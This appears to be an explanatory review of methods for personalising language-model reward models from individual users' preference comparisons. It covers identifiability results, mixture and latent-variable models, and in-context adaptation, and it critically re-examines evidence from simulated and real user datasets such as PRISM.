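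These theorems assume that everyone ranks every option, so they don't apply directly to a dataset of pairs. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) extends the non-identifiability argument to people who rank only their top few options or a subset. A model is "not identifiable" if some different populations produce identical rankings, but other populations may still be distinguishable. Towns X and Y, for example, each have two types and three options, too few for the general guarantee, but they are easy to distinguish using full rankings.

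Zhao and colleagues give the example of a 2008 analysis that divided voters in an Irish election into four blocs, based on their rankings of five candidates. The first theorem applies to four types when there are fewer than eight candidates, and the third theorem doesn't cover five candidates. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the votes equally well.

### Why a third option can help

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) assumes that a response's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that each person has their own weights, and that infinitely many people answer one question each. If each question asks for a comparison of two responses, the answers do not uniquely determine the distribution of weights in the population.

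The proof needs only a population in which half the people have one set of weights and the other half have the opposite weights. One half chooses any given option as often as the other half rejects it, so each option in a comparison is chosen 50 per cent of the time. The data would look the same if people were divided over length, divided over formality, or indifferent to everything.

With three responses, the symmetry no longer hides the division. Suppose a short, a medium and a long response score −1, 0 and 1 on a length feature, and people follow the Plackett-Luce model:

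| Population | Result for any pair | Share picking the medium response from three |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about length | 50% | 33% |
| Half have a weight of 1, half −1 | 50% | 24% |
| Half have a weight of 2, half −2 | 50% | 12% |

Fewer people choose the middle option when they are more strongly divided. Chidambaram and colleagues cite an earlier econometrics theorem and report that having each person choose once from three responses is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, provided the responses vary enough and some mild technical conditions hold.

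This result doesn't contradict the theorem that three options aren't enough for two types, because that theorem concerns three fixed options whose scores can be anything. Here people choose from many different sets of three, and the known features link the scores across sets. The result depends on having the right features, which a learner often lacks.

Chidambaram and colleagues' proof that pairs aren't enough covers only the case where each person makes one comparison, although they at one point extend the claim to any finite number. Raheja and Pochhi also omit this condition when they write that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. If people have weights of 2 or −2 and compare the medium response with the long one twice, they give the same answer both times in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent if nobody cares about length. Two comparisons from each person are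 therefore enough to reveal the division in this example.

Recovering the distribution of preferences also doesn't show who holds which preference. To infer a particular user's preferences, the learner needs answers from that user.

### Four ways to represent a person

The most common method for adapting a large model to one user is the weighted sum described earlier. During training, the learner fits the shared reward components and everyone's weights together. For a new person, it fits only that person's weights.

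Suppose one component scores brevity and another scores detail. Response A scores 2 for brevity and 0 for detail, while response B scores 0 for brevity and 2 for detail. A person who gives brevity a weight of 0.8 and detail a weight of 0.2 has a reward of 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the model predicts that she will choose A 77 per cent of the time. For someone with the opposite weights, it predicts 23 per cent. A shared reward model trained equally on both people would predict 50 per cent for each.

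A second method represents each person with a latent variable, a list of numbers that the model has to infer. An encoder network estimates these numbers, and its uncertainty about them, from a few of the person's comparisons. The reward model then takes the numbers as an extra input. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that earlier models of this kind can learn to ignore the latent variable when each person provides little data. People often provide little data. In PRISM, a public dataset with feedback from people in 75 countries, participants have an average of 5.7 conversations each.

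Lee and colleagues combine latent variables with shared components. Their encoder estimates a person's latent variables separately from each comparison, then averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. For example, if one comparison gives an estimate of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and another gives 4 with a standard deviation of 2, the combined estimate is 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.89. The model compares this estimate with a set of shared profiles, each with its own reward component, and gives the closest profiles the largest weights. It can do this for a new person without further training.

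A third method, a mixture, assumes that people belong to a limited number of types. Chidambaram and colleagues train one language model for each type by repeating two steps. They first use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, based on how well each model predicts all her choices. They then retrain every model, weighting each annotator's choices by the probability that she belongs to that model's type. Suppose there are two equally common types, and the first type's model gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 70 per cent while the second's gives each 40 per cent. The probability that she belongs to the first type is then 64 per cent after one choice and 99.6 per cent after ten.

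A mixture can also use a router, a network that decides how much weight each reward function should get for a particular request. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, first train several reward functions and a router on ordinary comparisons. They then improve the router with a smaller set of comparisons that come with context, such as the user's instructions. For each comparison, they calculate

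new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−loss / temperature),

and train the router to reproduce the new weights. If two reward functions start with equal weights and give the person's choice probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, their new weights are 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At that temperature, the update is Bayes' rule.

Shen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the loss of any single Bradley-Terry model, and this bound rises as the groups' choice probabilities move further apart. But for two of their training datasets, they turned ratings on separate criteria into comparisons and mixed them together. Separating those comparisons shows that the method can distinguish criteria, but it is weaker evidence that the method can distinguish people.

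### Learning from examples in the prompt

The fourth method includes some of a person's earlier choices in the model's input. The model uses them to predict her next choice without any fitting, just as a chatbot can follow a pattern from a few examples. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a simple transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can fail at this even with unlimited examples.

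Their transformer averages the differences between the chosen and rejected responses, then applies a fixed linear transformation to estimate the person's weights. But the average doesn't rise in proportion to the weights, because choices can't become more than 100 per cent consistent. Suppose each comparison involves two responses that differ by one unit on a single feature. Someone with a weight of 1 on that feature produces an average of 0.46, and someone with a weight of 4 produces 0.96. If the transformer multiplies by 2.16 to estimate the first person's weight correctly, it estimates the second person's weight as 2.1 instead of 4.

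Errors in the estimated weights can reverse a prediction. Suppose a person gives accuracy a weight of 4 and brevity a weight of 1. They prefer a response that is one unit more accurate and three units less brief than another, because it gains 4 points for accuracy and loses 3 for brevity. With estimated weights of 2.1 and 1, the transformer predicts the opposite preference, because the gain is only 2.1 points.

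Sun and colleagues' impossibility proof covers only a one-layer network with simplified attention, although they describe learning from comparisons in this way as impossible even for expressive transformers. In the example, an average of 0.96 corresponds to only one weight, so a network that could undo the curve would recover that weight. Sun and colleagues propose adding response times, which indicate how strong a preference is, and report improvements on synthetic data and real human decisions.

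### Results with simulated people

Methods that personalise from comparisons work well when language models play the users. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, trained a set of language models that each specialised in one measure of quality, with between 16 and 29 models per task. They started with equal weights on all the measures, updated the weights from a simulated person's comparisons, and averaged the specialised models' parameters in those proportions. The simulated people then compared the result with an equal blend of the same models:

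| Task | Win rate after 100 comparisons | Win rate after 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising radiology reports | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| Captioning images | 77.1% | 78.7% |
| Writing stories | 64.3% | 76.1% |

Ties don't count towards these rates. The personalised models already did better than the equal blend after 10 comparisons. The researchers also chose six pairs of simulated people with different tastes, and each of the 12 preferred the model fitted to their own choices over the one fitted to their counterpart's.

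The simulated users were unusually easy to learn from. The researchers showed every pair of responses in both orders and kept only the choices that stayed the same, which removed much of the inconsistency that real annotators would show. The same language model, given the same description of a person, supplied the training comparisons and judged the results. The gain was measured against an equal blend rather than a model fitted to what everybody likes, so part of it may come from tastes that all the simulated people shared. The only annotator in the human check was one of the researchers, who played a picture-book reader and a magazine editor.

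### Whether a person's own weights beat someone else's

A personalised reward model can predict a person's choices better than a general one without having learned anything specific to that person. If everyone dislikes rambling answers, fitting weights to one person's choices will improve predictions for everyone. To measure how much of the improvement is specific to that person, researchers can compare how well her own weights and those of a randomly chosen stranger predict choices of hers that were left out of the fitting.

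Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran this test on simulated and real people. Their method splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal adjustment. It allows negative weights, so one person can reward what another penalises.

| People | Comparisons per person | Advantage of own weights over a stranger's |
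|---|---|---|
| 60 simulated users | 240 | 40 percentage points |
| 200 users from the Community Alignment dataset | median of 225 | About 0 |
| 1,029 users from PRISM | Roughly a tenth as many as in Community Alignment | About 0 |

The simulated users had strongly conflicting tastes by design, and no single set of weights could predict their choices much better than chance. For the real users, the gain in accuracy came almost entirely from the shared weights. On Community Alignment, the shared weights predicted choices about 3 percentage points better than the pretrained reward model the researchers started from, and removing everyone's personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

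The personal adjustments were no more useful for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons each. Eldagla and colleagues also kept the shared weights fixed and fitted adjustments for 60 new people from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons. These adjustments never improved accuracy over the shared weights alone, and with 5 comparisons they lowered it by 1.2 points because the method was fitting noise.

To check whether the method could have found personal preferences in PRISM, the researchers divided users into two groups and altered the data so that the groups had opposite preferences on one dimension. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent, so PRISM contains enough data per person to reveal a difference of that strength. The method could still have missed weaker preferences, or preferences that the pretrained model's description of a response doesn't capture. Even among the simulated users, it matched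 only about half to their true preferences.

Some earlier evidence for personalisation also needs rechecking. Eldagla and colleagues reran LoRe, a 2025 method by Avinandan Bose and colleagues that uses shared components. They found that its published code formatted chosen responses as ordinary text but put brackets and quotation marks around rejected ones, so a model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. With the formatting corrected, accuracy on held-out choices fell from about 98 to about 59 per cent, no better than the pretrained reward model. Bose and colleagues confirmed in private correspondence that the error had affected their reported results.

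Other studies with real people are more encouraging, but they address different questions. Lee and colleagues report that their method predicted choices better than every alternative they tried on three benchmarks, including PRISM. They retrained the whole network that produces the components, whereas Eldagla and colleagues kept the pretrained description of each response fixed, which may explain the different findings. But better shared components could also raise the accuracy, so the result would be more convincing if they had compared it with predictions made using a stranger's weights. The earlier test, in which volunteers tended to prefer personalised responses to those of unmodified GPT-4o, would also be more convincing with a similar comparison, because the volunteers might have liked responses personalised for someone else almost as much.

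Asking people the same questions again could help explain why the personal weights didn't help in PRISM and Community Alignment. If people in those datasets disagreed with their own earlier answers nearly as often as they disagreed with each other, there would be little personal preference to learn. If they almost always repeated their answers, their differences would be real and lasting, and the problem would be the reward components or how the learner fits the weights.
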